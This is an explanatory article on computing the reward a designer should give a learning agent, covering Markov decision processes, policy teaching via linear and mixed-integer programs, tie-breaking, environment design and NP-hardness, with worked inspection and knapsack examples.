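# Computing the reward a designer should give a learning agent: a bilevel optimization problem

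## The designer's problem and the agent's problem

Reward design is the choice of a reward function for an agent that picks its own actions. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with sequences of decisions, an agent receives a number (the reward) after each action and adjusts its behaviour to make the total as large as possible. The designer chooses the rule that produces these numbers but cannot choose the agent's actions. The agent responds with whatever behaviour earns the most under that rule, and the designer bears the consequences. Finding the best reward is therefore a bilevel optimization problem, in which one optimization problem contains another. The outer problem is the designer's search over rewards, and the inner problem is the agent's search, for each reward, over ways of behaving.

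The agent can be a person as well as a computer program. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, had in mind teachers who hand out gold stars and parents who allow more television to a child who comes home after school. In *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, by Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024), the designer defends a computer network by planting fake hosts for an attacker to target.

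### Markov decision processes

The usual model of the agent's environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These probabilities make up the transition model. "Markov" means that they depend only on the current state and action. A reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to each action in each state, though some definitions use the state alone or also include the next state.

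A policy π specifies an action for each state or, if it is randomized, a probability for each action in each state. The agent tries to maximize its expected return, which is the expected sum of the rewards it receives by following its policy. If the task stops after a fixed number of steps (the horizon), this sum is finite. Otherwise it may not be. *Markov Decision Processes* (2022), a chapter of MIT lecture notes, compares a policy that earns 1 at every step with one that earns 2. The second looks better, but both totals grow to infinity, so they can't be used to rank the policies. The standard remedy is to multiply a reward t steps away by γ to the power t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the totals become 10 and 20, so the second policy ranks higher.

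The value V(s) of a state under a policy π is the expected discounted return from that state onwards. It equals the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands next:

V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′),

with the sum running over next states s′. The Q-function is the return from taking some action a once, whatever the policy prescribes, and following π from then on:

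Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

A policy is optimal when, in every state, the action it prescribes has the highest Q-value. An agent that has found such a policy has solved the inner problem.

### The bilevel problem

Textbook reinforcement learning has a single reward function. It does two jobs, as Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, pointed out: it evaluates the agent's performance and it guides the agent's behaviour. Bilevel reward design pulls the two apart. Let G be the reward function that measures what the designer gets, R any reward the agent has of its own, and b the bonus that the designer adds. Let V(π, r) stand for the expected return of policy π from the start state, counted in reward function r. The designer then has to solve

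maximize V(π(b), G) over all admissible bonuses b,

where π(b) maximizes V(π, R + b) over all policies π.

The policy π(b) is the agent's best response to the bonus b. If the agent has no reward of its own, R is zero and b is its entire reward. The bonus enters the designer's objective only through π(b), so changing b without changing the agent's behaviour does not affect the designer's return.

If the designer has to pay for the bonus, that last remark fails and the objective becomes V(π(b), G − b). Zhang and Parkes left this cost out of their main statement but showed in a footnote that replacing G with G − b includes it. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) includes the cost from the start, subtracting every payment from the designer's reward as one would a wage.

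"Admissible" refers to the limits on what the designer may offer, which differ between papers. Zhang and Parkes rule out punishments (b is never negative), cap the bonus in each state, and cap the expected total bonus under the policy the agent adopts. *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) applies the budget instead to the sum of the bonuses over all state-action pairs, including those the agent never reaches. A large bonus in a state the agent rarely visits therefore uses little of the budget under Zhang and Parkes's rule, but counts in full under the rule of Ben-Porat and colleagues.

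All of this assumes that the agent takes the bonus as a fact about its environment. Zhang and Parkes state that the agent plans for R + b and does not consider how its behaviour now might affect its later incentives. The model therefore excludes strategic behaviour, such as a child dawdling today to earn a bigger bribe tomorrow.

Economists studied this structure long before anyone applied it to MDPs. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a move and a follower responds to it. Principal-agent theory, developed since the 1970s, studies a principal who delegates a task and designs the agent's pay. Much of that theory deals with actions the principal cannot observe (moral hazard) or information that only the agent has (adverse selection). Reward design for MDPs typically sets both aside, as Wu and colleagues remark, and is difficult because of the long sequence of decisions. Zhang and Parkes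 brought the problem into MDPs in 2008 under the name of policy teaching.

A separate line of work began by asking which reward function evolution would build into a learning animal. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, defined the optimal reward function as the one that maximizes expected fitness over a distribution of environments. In one of their simulations, fitness was the number of time steps on which a creature was not hungry, but the creature could not eat while thirsty. Of the 3,240 reward functions they tried, every one that beat the best reward based on fitness alone also penalized thirst, even though thirst had no direct effect on fitness. Sorg's dissertation replaced evolution with a human designer and called the task the optimal reward problem.

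### When the designer can hand over its own objective

The problem is trivial if rewards cost the designer nothing and have no upper limit, and if the agent has no reward of its own, optimizes perfectly, and has the same transition model as the designer. The designer can then set b = G, and the agent will maximize V(π, G), which is the designer's own objective, so no other reward can lead to a better policy. Several policies may tie for the best, but they are all worth the same to the designer. The designer doesn't need to know how to solve the MDP, since the agent does that part.

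Sorg reached the same conclusion by comparing agents. The best agent that one could build with no limit on computation does no better with a specially designed reward than with the designer's own. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) say more bluntly in *Strong Mitigation* that solving the optimal reward problem helps only limited agents. Both statements are about an agent with no competing interests of its own.

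If bonuses are free and unlimited and the designer knows the agent's own reward R, the trivial solution still works. The designer sets b = G − R, and the agent again maximizes G. If bonuses can't be negative, the designer can add a constant large enough to keep them from going below zero. In an MDP with a fixed horizon, or with no end, every policy earns that constant at every step, so the agent's ranking of policies doesn't change. Costly bonuses also cause little difficulty if the agent has no reward of its own and optimizes perfectly. Such an agent responds to one hundredth of G exactly as it responds to G, so the designer can make the bonuses tiny. The difficulty arises when bonuses are costly and the agent has its own reward, because the bonuses must then make up for what the agent loses by changing its behavior.

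Ben-Porat and colleagues give a small example with two decisions in a row and a budget of 1 for bonuses. Without a bonus, the agent takes a path worth 8 to it and 2 to the designer. The designer's favorite path is worth 5 to the designer but only 6 to the agent, and a bonus of 1 can't make up the difference of 2. A third path is worth 7 to the agent and 3.5 to the designer. The designer spends its whole budget on this path, raising the agent's return to 8 and getting 3.5 for itself.

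The trivial solution can also fail without any conflict of interest, when the agent's planning or learning is limited. In Sorg's "Fish-or-Bait" experiment, a simulated agent lives for a fixed number of time steps on a six-by-six grid with worms in one corner and fish in another. The designer counts 0.04 for each worm eaten and 1 for each fish. Worms are easy to eat, but to eat a fish the agent has to carry a worm across the grid without eating it and then eat at the fish corner, which takes about 12,000 steps to learn. Sorg searched a grid of possible rewards separately for each length of life. For lives between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward heavily penalized eating fish, the reverse of the designer's own preference, because an agent that learned to fish would have too little time left to benefit from the skill. From 26,000 steps on, the best reward penalized eating worms so that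 they would not distract the agent from fishing. An agent with the designer's own reward, even after Sorg tuned it by adding the best constant, learned to fish only when its life was about 40,000 steps long.

The experiment shows that such rewards exist, but not that they are worth searching for, since Sorg found them by brute force, running the agent many times for each candidate. The general guarantee is just as weak, because the optimal reward by definition does at least as well as the designer's own whenever the designer's own is among the candidates. Bratman and colleagues therefore distinguish "weak mitigation", where a better reward exists, from "strong mitigation", where the designer still gains after using part of its limited computing power for the search.

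The remaining condition is that the designer and the agent share a transition model. An agent that assigns different probabilities to the consequences of its actions can maximize G correctly under its own model and still choose a policy that serves the designer badly. Yılmaz and colleagues observe that earlier formulations of the principal-agent MDP assume a shared model. The example that follows also assumes one.

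### An inspection example

An agent handles one part. It can inspect the part, which lowers its own payoff by 1, or skip the inspection, which leaves its payoff unchanged. The part comes out clean with probability 0.9 if the agent inspects it and 0.5 if it doesn't. A clean part is worth 10 to the designer, and a dirty one is worth nothing. The designer can see whether the part is clean but not whether the agent inspected it, so it offers the agent a bonus x only for a clean part.

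This is an MDP with one step, two actions and two possible next states. The agent's Q-value is 0.9x − 1 for inspecting and 0.5x for skipping. Inspecting is a best response when 0.9x − 1 ≥ 0.5x, or x ≥ 2.5. The designer keeps 10 − x from each clean part, so its expected net return is 0.9(10 − x) if the agent inspects and 0.5(10 − x) if it skips.

| Bonus x | Agent's return from inspecting | Agent's return from skipping | Best response | Designer's net return |
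|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.00 | skip | 5.00 |
| 1 | −0.10 | 0.50 | skip | 4.50 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.00 | skip | 4.00 |
| 2.4 | 1.16 | 1.20 | skip | 3.80 |
| 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | either | 6.75 if it inspects, 3.75 if it skips |
| 2.6 | 1.34 | 1.30 | inspect | 6.66 |
| 3 | 1.70 | 1.50 | inspect | 6.30 |
| 4 | 2.60 | 2.00 | inspect | 5.40 |
| 5 | 3.50 | 2.50 | inspect | 4.50 |

The best bonus is 2.5, which brings the designer 6.75, against 5 with no bonus. Every smaller positive bonus is worse than none, because the designer pays for clean parts that it would have got anyway. Raising the bonus above 2.5 doesn't change the agent's behaviour, and above about 4.44 the designer would do better to pay nothing. The designer's return falls as the bonus grows, except at 2.5, where it jumps by 3, so a designer who started at zero and made small adjustments would conclude that bonuses do not work.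 Larger MDPs have many such jumps, so two bonuses can be arbitrarily close and still bring the designer very different returns. Ben-Porat and colleagues give this as the reason why conventional bilevel optimization tools do not help with their problem.

If the designer could observe the inspection, it could pay 1 for it and keep 9 − 1 = 8. Paying by outcome costs the designer 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25 on average, and the agent keeps the difference of 1.25 as profit. The designer cannot avoid this as long as payments can't be negative, a rule economists call limited liability. Without the rule, the designer could pay 1.25 for a clean part and charge 1.25 for a dirty one. The agent would then net zero on average whether it inspected or skipped, and the designer would get the full 8 if the agent chose to inspect.

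### Ties

At x = 2.5 the agent is indifferent, and the designer's return is 6.75 only if the agent chooses to inspect. The bilevel problem therefore needs a rule for breaking ties. Most authors assume that the agent breaks them in the designer's favour. Wu and colleagues call the designer's return under that assumption the optimistic value of a bonus. They use "pessimistic value" for the designer's return when the agent picks whichever of its best responses is worst for the designer. At x = 2.5 the optimistic value is 6.75 and the pessimistic value is 3.75. Game theorists call the equilibrium a strong Stackelberg equilibrium if the leader, here the designer, assumes ties will be broken in its favour, and a weak one if it assumes they will be broken against it.

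Favourable ties are mathematically convenient because the bonuses that make a given policy a best response form a closed set, which includes its boundary, and the cheapest of them usually lies on that boundary. Unfavourable ties exclude the boundary point, so there may be no best bonus. In the inspection example, a bonus of 2.51 is better than 2.52, and 2.501 is better still, so the designer's return approaches 6.75 without reaching it. The loss is negligible in practice, since a designer worried about unfavourable ties can offer a cent more.

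A tight budget rules out that solution. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, an agent on a small grid can walk to a goal worth 3 or a goal worth 2. The designer may place a reward of at most 1 on a square on the way to the lesser goal, and it gains 1 if the agent passes that square. Spending the whole budget only makes the two routes equally good for the agent. The designer gets 1 if ties are broken in its favour; otherwise it gets 0, whatever bonus it chooses within the budget. The 3.5 in Ben-Porat and colleagues' example also depends on a tie, and they acknowledge that their tie-breaking assumption is made *with* loss of generality.

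Zhang and Parkes prevent ties by requiring the agent to value the intended action above every other action by at least a small strictness margin ε. In the inspection example, this means 0.4x − 1 ≥ ε, so the bonus rises to 2.5 + 2.5ε and the designer's net return falls to 6.75 − 2.25ε. A margin of 0.1 raises the bonus to 2.75 and lowers the designer's net return to 6.525.

The requirement can also be stricter than the designer needs. When Wu and colleagues remove one obstacle from their grid, each of the two routes gains a twin that gives the agent exactly the same reward under every possible bonus. No policy can then be the only best response, and no bonus achieves a margin over every other action. But the designer does not care which of two twins the agent takes. It only needs to rule out ties between policies that it values differently.

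## Exact solutions when the agent's reward and model are known

A designer that knows the agent's own reward R and the transition model can compute its best bonus exactly if the MDP is small. The difficulty depends mainly on whether the designer has already chosen a policy for the agent. For example, a parent who wants the child to walk straight home only has to find the smallest bonus that makes this the child's best response. If the parent instead wants the best behaviour they can get with a limited amount of television, they also have to search over the child's policies.

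### Inducing a policy chosen in advance

The easier task relies on a result from inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer infers an agent's reward from its behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterized all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and write it as a vector R with one entry per state. Let P_π be the matrix whose row for state s contains the probabilities of the next states when the agent follows π. The equation for the value of a policy becomes V = R + γP_πV, so

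V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix. The immediate reward R(s) is the same for every action in s, so it cancels out when the Q-values are compared, and only the expected value of the next state matters. Let P_a be the matrix of next-state probabilities when the agent takes action a in every state. Then π is optimal exactly when

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a,

where the inequality has to hold in every row. For a fixed π, everything to the left of R is a matrix of known numbers, so these inequalities are linear in R. An MDP with 20 states and 5 actions has 80 of them, because each state has four alternatives to the intended action. If the reward also depends on the action, each inequality gains a term for the difference in immediate reward and stays linear.

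The inequalities are too permissive to identify an unknown reward. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies them all, since it makes the agent indifferent between all policies. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) therefore adds a criterion that favours rewards under which the observed action has a much higher value than the next-best action, with a penalty on large rewards. The designer, by contrast, already knows R and needs a bonus b such that R + b satisfies the inequalities for the policy it wants.

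Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, a workshop paper from the same year as their paper on value-based policy teaching, find the cheapest such bonus. For a target policy π, they solve

minimize V_b(start)

subject to

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹(R + b) ≥ ε for every action a other than the intended one,

V_b = b + γP_πV_b,

V_b(start) ≤ D,

b ≥ 0.

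V_b is the expected discounted bonus under the target policy, and D is the budget. The last line rules out punishments, and ε is the strictness margin. The Q-values differ by at least γε because the inequality compares next-state values before discounting. The objective and constraints are linear, so standard linear programming software can solve the problem in polynomial time. The solver also detects when no bonus satisfies the constraints, in which case the designer cannot strictly induce the policy with that margin and budget.

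In the inspection example, the linear program minimizes 0.9x subject to 0.4x − 1 ≥ ε and x ≥ 0. The expected payment is at least 2.25, so a designer with a budget of 2 cannot get the agent to inspect, even though inspection would add 4 to the designer's expected revenue.

The linear program requires the intended action to be the best one in every state, including states the agent will never reach, which can rule out a bonus that would have worked. Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009), in *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning*, extend the method to partial target policies, which leave some states open. Savas, Gupta and Topcu (2020), in *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design*, specify only a set of states the agent should reach with the highest possible probability. Their designer has no budget limit and wants to pay as little as possible. If the designer knows the agent's reward,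 it can find the best sequence of bonuses in polynomial time. Their main model assumes an agent that maximizes its immediate reward, though an appendix extends the methods to agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead.

A bonus that depends only on the state cannot make every policy strictly optimal, however large it is. Zhang and Parkes give the example of an MDP with two states, in each of which the agent can stay or move to the other. Suppose the designer wants the agent to stay wherever it is. Staying is strictly better in a state only if that state is worth more than the other, which cannot be true of both states at once. The best the designer can do is to make the states equally valuable, which leaves the agent indifferent. A bonus that depends on the action solves this, because the designer can reward staying directly. In general, when rewards can depend on actions, some reward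 function makes any given policy strictly optimal, although the designer's budget may be too small for it.

In this linear program, the optimality inequalities use P_π to describe what the agent expects to happen, which determines whether it will comply. The equation for V_b also uses P_π, but to describe what actually happens and so calculate how much reward the designer will give. Zhang and Parkes use the same matrix in both places, which is correct only if the agent's transition model is the true one.

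### When the policy is also a variable

In value-based policy teaching, the designer maximizes its own return over all the policies it can induce. This suits a teacher who approves of many study methods but doesn't know which of them a limited supply of gold stars can motivate a student to adopt. The designer could solve the linear program above for every policy, but 20 states and 5 actions already give 5²⁰ policies, or about 95 trillion. The problem is NP-hard, as the next section explains.

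Zhang and Parkes formulate the problem as a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here, those are binary variables X(s, a), one for each state and action. X(s, a) is 1 if the agent's best response takes action a in state s, and 0 otherwise. Exactly one of them must be 1 in each state, so together they define a policy.

The constraints that describe the agent are

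Q(s, a) = R(s) + b(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

V(s) ≥ Q(s, a),

V(s) ≤ Q(s, a) + M(1 − X(s, a)),

for every state s and action a, where M is a large constant. If X(s, a) = 1, the term with M vanishes and the two inequalities force V(s) to equal Q(s, a). Since V(s) is also at least as large as every other Q-value in that state, the chosen action must be a best one. If X(s, a) = 0, the term with M makes the upper limit so high that it has no effect. Programmers call this the big-M method. Its purpose here is to avoid multiplying X by Q, which would make the program nonlinear.

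The designer's value function V_G follows the same pattern with its own reward:

Q_G(s, a) = G(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_G(s′),

Q_G(s, a) − M_G(1 − X(s, a)) ≤ V_G(s) ≤ Q_G(s, a) + M_G(1 − X(s, a)).

V_G(s) need not be at least as large as every Q_G(s, a), since the agent chooses the action and may choose one that is bad for the designer. Both limits are needed to tie V_G(s) to that choice. A third set of constraints, which has the same form with b in place of G, defines the expected spending V_b. The program maximizes V_G(start) subject to all these constraints, the budget V_b(start) ≤ D, and the limit 0 ≤ b(s) ≤ b_max on the bonus in each state.

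Zhang and Parkes impose their strictness margin by adding

V(s) − Q(s, a) + εX(s, a) ≥ ε.

For the chosen action, V(s) − Q(s, a) is zero and X(s, a) is 1, so the constraint becomes ε ≥ ε, which always holds. For any other action, X(s, a) is zero, so its Q-value must be at least ε below that of the chosen action.

The transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) occur three times in this program, once for each value function. They represent the agent's predictions in its own Q-function, and the true consequences of its actions in the other two, which determine what the designer earns and pays. So the mixed-integer program relies on the same assumption as the linear program, but here an error can also make the designer aim for the wrong policy.

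### The inspection example as a mixed-integer program

The inspection example needs only two binary variables. X₁ is 1 if the agent inspects, and X₂ is 1 if it skips. The cost of inspecting depends on the action, so it goes directly into the agent's Q-value. The bonus x for a clean part can be any number from 0 to 10.

| Expected amount | If the agent inspects | If the agent skips |
|---|---|---|
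| Agent's return | 0.9x − 1 | 0.5x |
| Designer's return before paying the bonus | 9 | 5 |
| Bonus paid | 0.9x | 0.5x |
| Designer's net return | 9 − 0.9x | 5 − 0.5x |

Since the designer pays for the bonus here, the objective is its net return, W. The program is

maximize W

subject to

V ≥ 0.9x − 1 and V ≥ 0.5x,

V ≤ 0.9x − 1 + M(1 − X₁),

V ≤ 0.5x + M(1 − X₂),

9 − 0.9x − M(1 − X₁) ≤ W ≤ 9 − 0.9x + M(1 − X₁),

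5 − 0.5x − M(1 − X₂) ≤ W ≤ 5 − 0.5x + M(1 − X₂),

X₁ + X₂ = 1, with X₁ and X₂ each 0 or 1, and 0 ≤ x ≤ 10.

With X₁ = 1, the constraints on V require x ≥ 2.5, and the designer's best net return is 6.75. With X₂ = 1, the constraints require x ≤ 2.5, and the best choice is x = 0, which gives a net return of 5. The program therefore selects X₁ = 1 and x = 2.5, the same bonus as in the earlier table.

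A budget D requires a third value, B, for the expected bonus, with B ≤ D. B is 0.9x if the agent inspects and 0.5x if it skips. With D = 2, no bonus satisfies the constraints when X₁ = 1, so the designer gives no bonus and gets 5.

Checking both cases by hand is easy, but for larger problems solvers are designed to avoid checking every case. They usually begin by allowing the binary variables to take fractional values, which leaves a linear program. Its optimum is an upper bound on what the designer can get. They then fix some of the variables at 0 or 1, compute new bounds, and discard any branch whose bound is below the value of the best solution found so far.

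This works much better if M is small. M = 4 is large enough for the inspection example, and the first bound is then 8, reasonably close to the true optimum of 6.75. With M = 100, the program has exactly the same solutions but the first bound is 57, which is useless because the designer can't earn more than 9. Zhang and Parkes accordingly set each constant as low as they can without excluding valid solutions. For the agent's value function, they use

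M = (b_max + max R − min R) / (1 − γ),

which is the gap between the highest and lowest returns that any policy could produce. The constant grows quickly as the discount factor approaches 1. The denominator makes it about 3.3 times the range of rewards at γ = 0.7, but 100 times the range at γ = 0.99.

### How large a problem can be solved

Zhang and Parkes tested the program on a simulated child walking home from school across a grid. The child can move in the four compass directions or stay put. It likes home and the park, dislikes the road, and without incentives may go to the park and stay there. The parents want it to come home, preferably without stopping at the park. Zhang and Parkes set the budget so that the parents could usually get the child to come home after visiting the park, but could rarely get it to come straight home. Some instances had equal rewards on all road squares,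 some had random rewards on the road squares, and others had random rewards everywhere.

Using version 10.1 of CPLEX, a commercial solver, on a 2.4 GHz Pentium IV with 2 GB of memory, problems with 16 states took about 20 seconds and problems with 20 states took 4 to 7 minutes. Zhang and Parkes observe that the growth appears to be exponential. Their figures imply that the time roughly doubled with each added state, while the number of policies grew fivefold, so the solver was clearly skipping most policies. If the doubling continued, 30 states would have taken days on the same machine, and a computer a thousand times faster would handle only about ten more states in the same time. The experiments also used a discount factor of 0.7, which keeps M small, so a designer who cares about the distant future would have a harder program to solve.

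The linear program for a fixed policy scales much better. In a workshop paper, Zhang and Parkes report using linear programs on MDPs with up to 100 states, in a simulated advertising network where the designer also had to learn the agent's reward.

Wu and colleagues describe a newer exact method that replaces the policy with its occupancy measure m(s, a), the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. The expected return is the sum of m(s, a) times the reward over all states and actions, which is linear in m. For a fixed bonus, the agent's problem becomes a linear program, and linear programming theory gives conditions that hold exactly when m is optimal. Each state must have a value that is at least the Q-value of every action and equal to the Q-value of any action the agent uses. So for each state and action, either m(s, a) is zero or the gap between the state's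 value and the action's Q-value is zero. Binary variables again encode this either-or condition, and the result is another mixed-integer program.

Two policies that differ only in states the agent never reaches have the same occupancy measure, so the designer can treat them as one.

Wu and colleagues also use a mixed-integer program to compute a bonus that gives the designer its best return no matter how the agent breaks ties. Unlike Zhang and Parkes's strictness constraint, their method does not require the agent to have a unique best response. They prove that such a bonus exists if the designer could achieve its best return without spending its whole budget when ties are broken in the designer's favour. Their model also has a single transition function, which determines the possible occupancy measures, and both parties' returns are sums over the same occupancy measure.

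### Changing the environment instead of the reward

A designer who wants more people to upload content to a website can pay them, but can also make the upload button easier to find. Zhang, Chen and Parkes (2009), in *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, treat reward as one of many things a designer might change. Their framework has six components:

- the environment e;
- the agent model, which consists of parameters θ for the agent's preferences and abilities, and a function f that gives the decisions the agent might make in each environment;
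- the change Δ that the designer makes to the environment;
- the admissibility condition, which limits the changes and may depend on the agent's decisions;
- the environment transition function F, which gives the new environment e′ = F(e, Δ);
- the goal function, which gives the designer's payoff from the agent's decision and the change.

F describes the effect of the designer's change, not the transition model of an MDP. In policy teaching, θ includes the agent's own reward, f returns the agent's optimal policies, and Δ is the bonus. Zhang, Chen and Parkes assume that the agent breaks ties against the designer, so the designer looks for the admissible change with the highest pessimistic value.

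To solve such a problem, the designer needs a description of all the combinations of parameters and environments that lead to a given decision. The inequalities from inverse reinforcement learning provide one. Zhang, Chen and Parkes derive another for an agent that solves a linear program, such as choosing the mix of tasks with the lowest total cost, where the designer can change the cost of each task. If the designer wants a particular decision and has a linear goal function, it can find the best change by solving another linear program. This program also requires the decision to remain optimal when any single cost rises or falls slightly, so that the agent has no other optimal decision.

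Changing the transition probabilities of an MDP is harder than changing its rewards. The agent's Q-function contains the product of P(s′ | s, a) and V(s′). If the designer can change only the reward, P is known and the product is linear in V. If the designer can also change P, both factors are unknown, and the linear program for a target policy no longer applies. Zhang and Parkes warned in their workshop paper that finding the environments that induce a given policy might take a lot of computation, because changes to anything other than the reward may not enter linearly.

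In *Cultivating Desired Behaviour*, Rabinovich, Dufton and colleagues (2010) changed only the environment's dynamics, not the agent's reward. They compare this to giving a child training wheels, which help the child balance on a bicycle, whereas the promise of candy only makes the child try harder. In their model, the agent computes its policy by policy iteration, a standard algorithm that alternates between evaluating the current policy and improving it. The designer can adjust the transition probabilities between rounds. Its penalty measures how far the resulting sequence of states and actions departs from what would happen if the agent followed the target policy in the original environment. Deviations from the target policy and changes to the dynamics therefore both add to the penalty.

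They tested this on a four-by-four grid of hilly terrain, where steps uphill often fail. The agent needed four rounds to find the shortest path to its goal on its own, and three with the designer's help. In a second experiment, the designer diverted the agent to a longer route around the edge of the grid. This took four rounds and cost the designer 7.17 units, compared with 2.15 for helping the agent find the shortest path sooner. In the last round, the transition probabilities still differed from the originals by 0.036 on average. If the designer then restored the original terrain, an agent that kept planning would presumably go back to the shortest path. The comparison with training wheels therefore fits only the first experiment, where the target policy is also the agent's best one.

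Rabinovich and colleagues also give a case in which incentives fail. The agent is on a two-by-two grid with its goal in the lower right corner. From the lower left, the designer wants it to take a detour by going up, then right, then down. Suppose moves always succeed and bonuses depend only on the agent's location. For the agent to prefer each step of the detour to staying put, the cells must increase in value along the detour, so the lower right cell must be worth more than the upper left one. But then an agent in the lower left does better to step right than to step up. No bonus can therefore make the detour strictly optimal, but Rabinovich and colleagues got the agent to take it by changing the dynamics.

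This is the same obstacle as in Zhang and Parkes's two-state example, and it disappears if the designer can reward actions. A sufficiently large bonus for every action that matches the target policy would make the detour optimal. Rewarding only the step up would fail, because the agent could step back down and collect the bonus again. Rabinovich and colleagues limit their claim to the incentive methods available at the time, which attached rewards to states. Their example shows that changing the dynamics can succeed where bonuses for states fail, which matters when the designer can't observe or reward individual actions, or doesn't have the budget to reward them.

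Later work often combines the two approaches. In *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment* (2024), the designer's decision can affect the rewards, the transition probabilities and the starting state all at once. *Markov Decision Process Design* (2023) covers one-off choices that shape several later MDPs, and formulates the problem as a mixed-integer bilevel program for existing solvers. *Learning to Design Games* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2017) generates mazes that make the route to the exit as long as possible for an agent looking for the shortest one.

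A change to the dynamics affects the agent's choices only if the agent takes it into account. Zhang, Chen and Parkes assume that the agent fully perceives every part of the environment relevant to its decisions. They mention that one could define f on the agent's perceptions instead, but don't pursue this. Rabinovich and colleagues likewise have the agent plan with the altered transition probabilities as soon as the designer has set them, and use the same probabilities to compute the designer's cost.

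In the inspection example, the agent inspects if the bonus is at least 1 divided by the amount it believes inspection adds to the probability of a clean part. Suppose the designer switches to a cheaper material that lowers this probability from 0.5 to 0.4 for uninspected parts and leaves it at 0.9 for inspected ones. If the agent knows about the change, the required bonus falls from 2.5 to 2, and the designer's net return rises from 6.75 to 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, not counting the savings on material. But if the agent still believes the probability is 0.5, it will skip the inspection at a bonus of 2, and the designer will get 0.4 × 8 = 3.2.

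## How hard the problem is, and which cases can be approximated

In Zhang and Parkes's experiments, the solving time roughly doubled with each added state. A better algorithm is unlikely to remove this exponential growth, because value-based policy teaching is NP-hard. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it (one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size) would yield a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

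### The knapsack reduction

The proof by Zhang and Parkes starts from the knapsack problem, a well-known NP-hard problem in which someone has to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. They turn any knapsack problem into a policy-teaching problem with the same solution, so a fast algorithm for policy teaching would also be a fast algorithm for the knapsack problem. Let item i have value v_i and weight c_i, and let C be the capacity of the knapsack. The construction has five steps:

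1. The agent passes the items one by one and either takes or leaves each of them. Each choice leads to its own state, so n items need 2n + 2 states, including a start and an end.
2. Taking item i costs the agent c_i, and leaving it costs nothing. Without a bonus, the agent takes nothing.
3. The designer gains v_i if the agent takes item i.
4. A bonus of c_i in the state "item i taken" makes up for the agent's loss, so the agent takes the item, assuming that it breaks ties in the designer's favour. With a smaller bonus, the agent leaves the item and the designer pays nothing.
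5. The designer's budget is C. Its total payment equals the total weight of the items taken, so the budget does the job of the capacity.

The agent reaches item i after i steps, so discounting would shrink the weights and values of later items. Zhang and Parkes cancel this by multiplying the weight and value of item i by γ⁻ⁱ. With γ = 0.9, taking an item of weight 30 in third place reduces the agent's reward by about 41.2 at that step, which is equivalent to 30 at the start.

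Suppose there are three items with values 60, 100 and 120 and weights 10, 20 and 30, and the budget is 50.

| Items the agent takes | Bonuses paid | Designer's return |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| first | 10 | 60 |
| second | 20 | 100 |
| third | 30 | 120 |
| first and second | 30 | 160 |
| first and third | 40 | 180 |
| second and third | 50 | 220 |
| all three | 60 | over budget |

Picking the items with the most value per unit of weight can miss the best set. The ratios are 6, 5 and 4, so the designer would pick the first two items and get 160, with 20 left, which is not enough for the third item. The best choice is the second and third items, which give 220. Picking by ratio would work if the designer could use its last 20 on two thirds of the third item, but the agent either takes an item or leaves it. Checking every set is easy with three items, but 50 items have more than a quadrillion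 sets.

The problem remains NP-hard if the designer subtracts the bonuses from its return. Zhang and Parkes use the same construction but raise the designer's gain from item i to v_i + c_i, so that the designer keeps v_i after paying the agent c_i. The proof still needs the spending limit, because without it the designer would buy every item.

### Jumps in the designer's return

The knapsack example has jumps like the one in the inspection example. Raising the bonuses for the second and third items from 19.99 and 29.99 to 20 and 30 raises the designer's return from 0 to 220 (all amounts as valued at the start). A plot of the return against the three bonuses would consist of flat steps, one for each set of items.

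The usual methods for bilevel optimization fail here. Gradient methods calculate how the solution of the inner problem changes when the outer variables change slightly, and move the outer variables in the direction that improves the outer objective. On a flat step the solution doesn't change, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction. At the edge of a step the gradient doesn't exist. If the designer subtracts its payments from its objective, the gradient can point the wrong way, as it does at a bonus of zero in the inspection example.

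Another standard method replaces the inner problem with the conditions its solution must satisfy. For an MDP, these include the either-or conditions of the mixed-integer program, so the designer still has to search through combinations of actions. Searching a grid of bonuses is no better, because 100 levels for each of 20 states give 10⁴⁰ combinations, and the best of them can still be far worse than the true optimum if the grid just misses an edge.

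One approach is to assume that the agent's response changes smoothly with the bonus, as the gradient methods in the next section do. Another is to round every bonus up, because a bonus slightly higher than necessary costs only a little more, while one slightly too low achieves nothing. A designer with some money to spare can therefore consider only round-number bonuses, and the approximation algorithms of Ben-Porat and colleagues rely on this.

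### Trees with random transitions

Ben-Porat and colleagues first show that even very short problems are hard. In their version of the knapsack problem, the agent is sent to one of n states with equal probability and makes a single decision there. One action gives both parties nothing, while the other lowers the agent's return by c_i and raises the designer's by v_i. The budget has to cover every bonus offered, so the designer must set aside c_i for each state in which it wants the second action. Choosing those states is the knapsack problem. With the three items above, the designer's best expected return is 220/3, or about 73.3.

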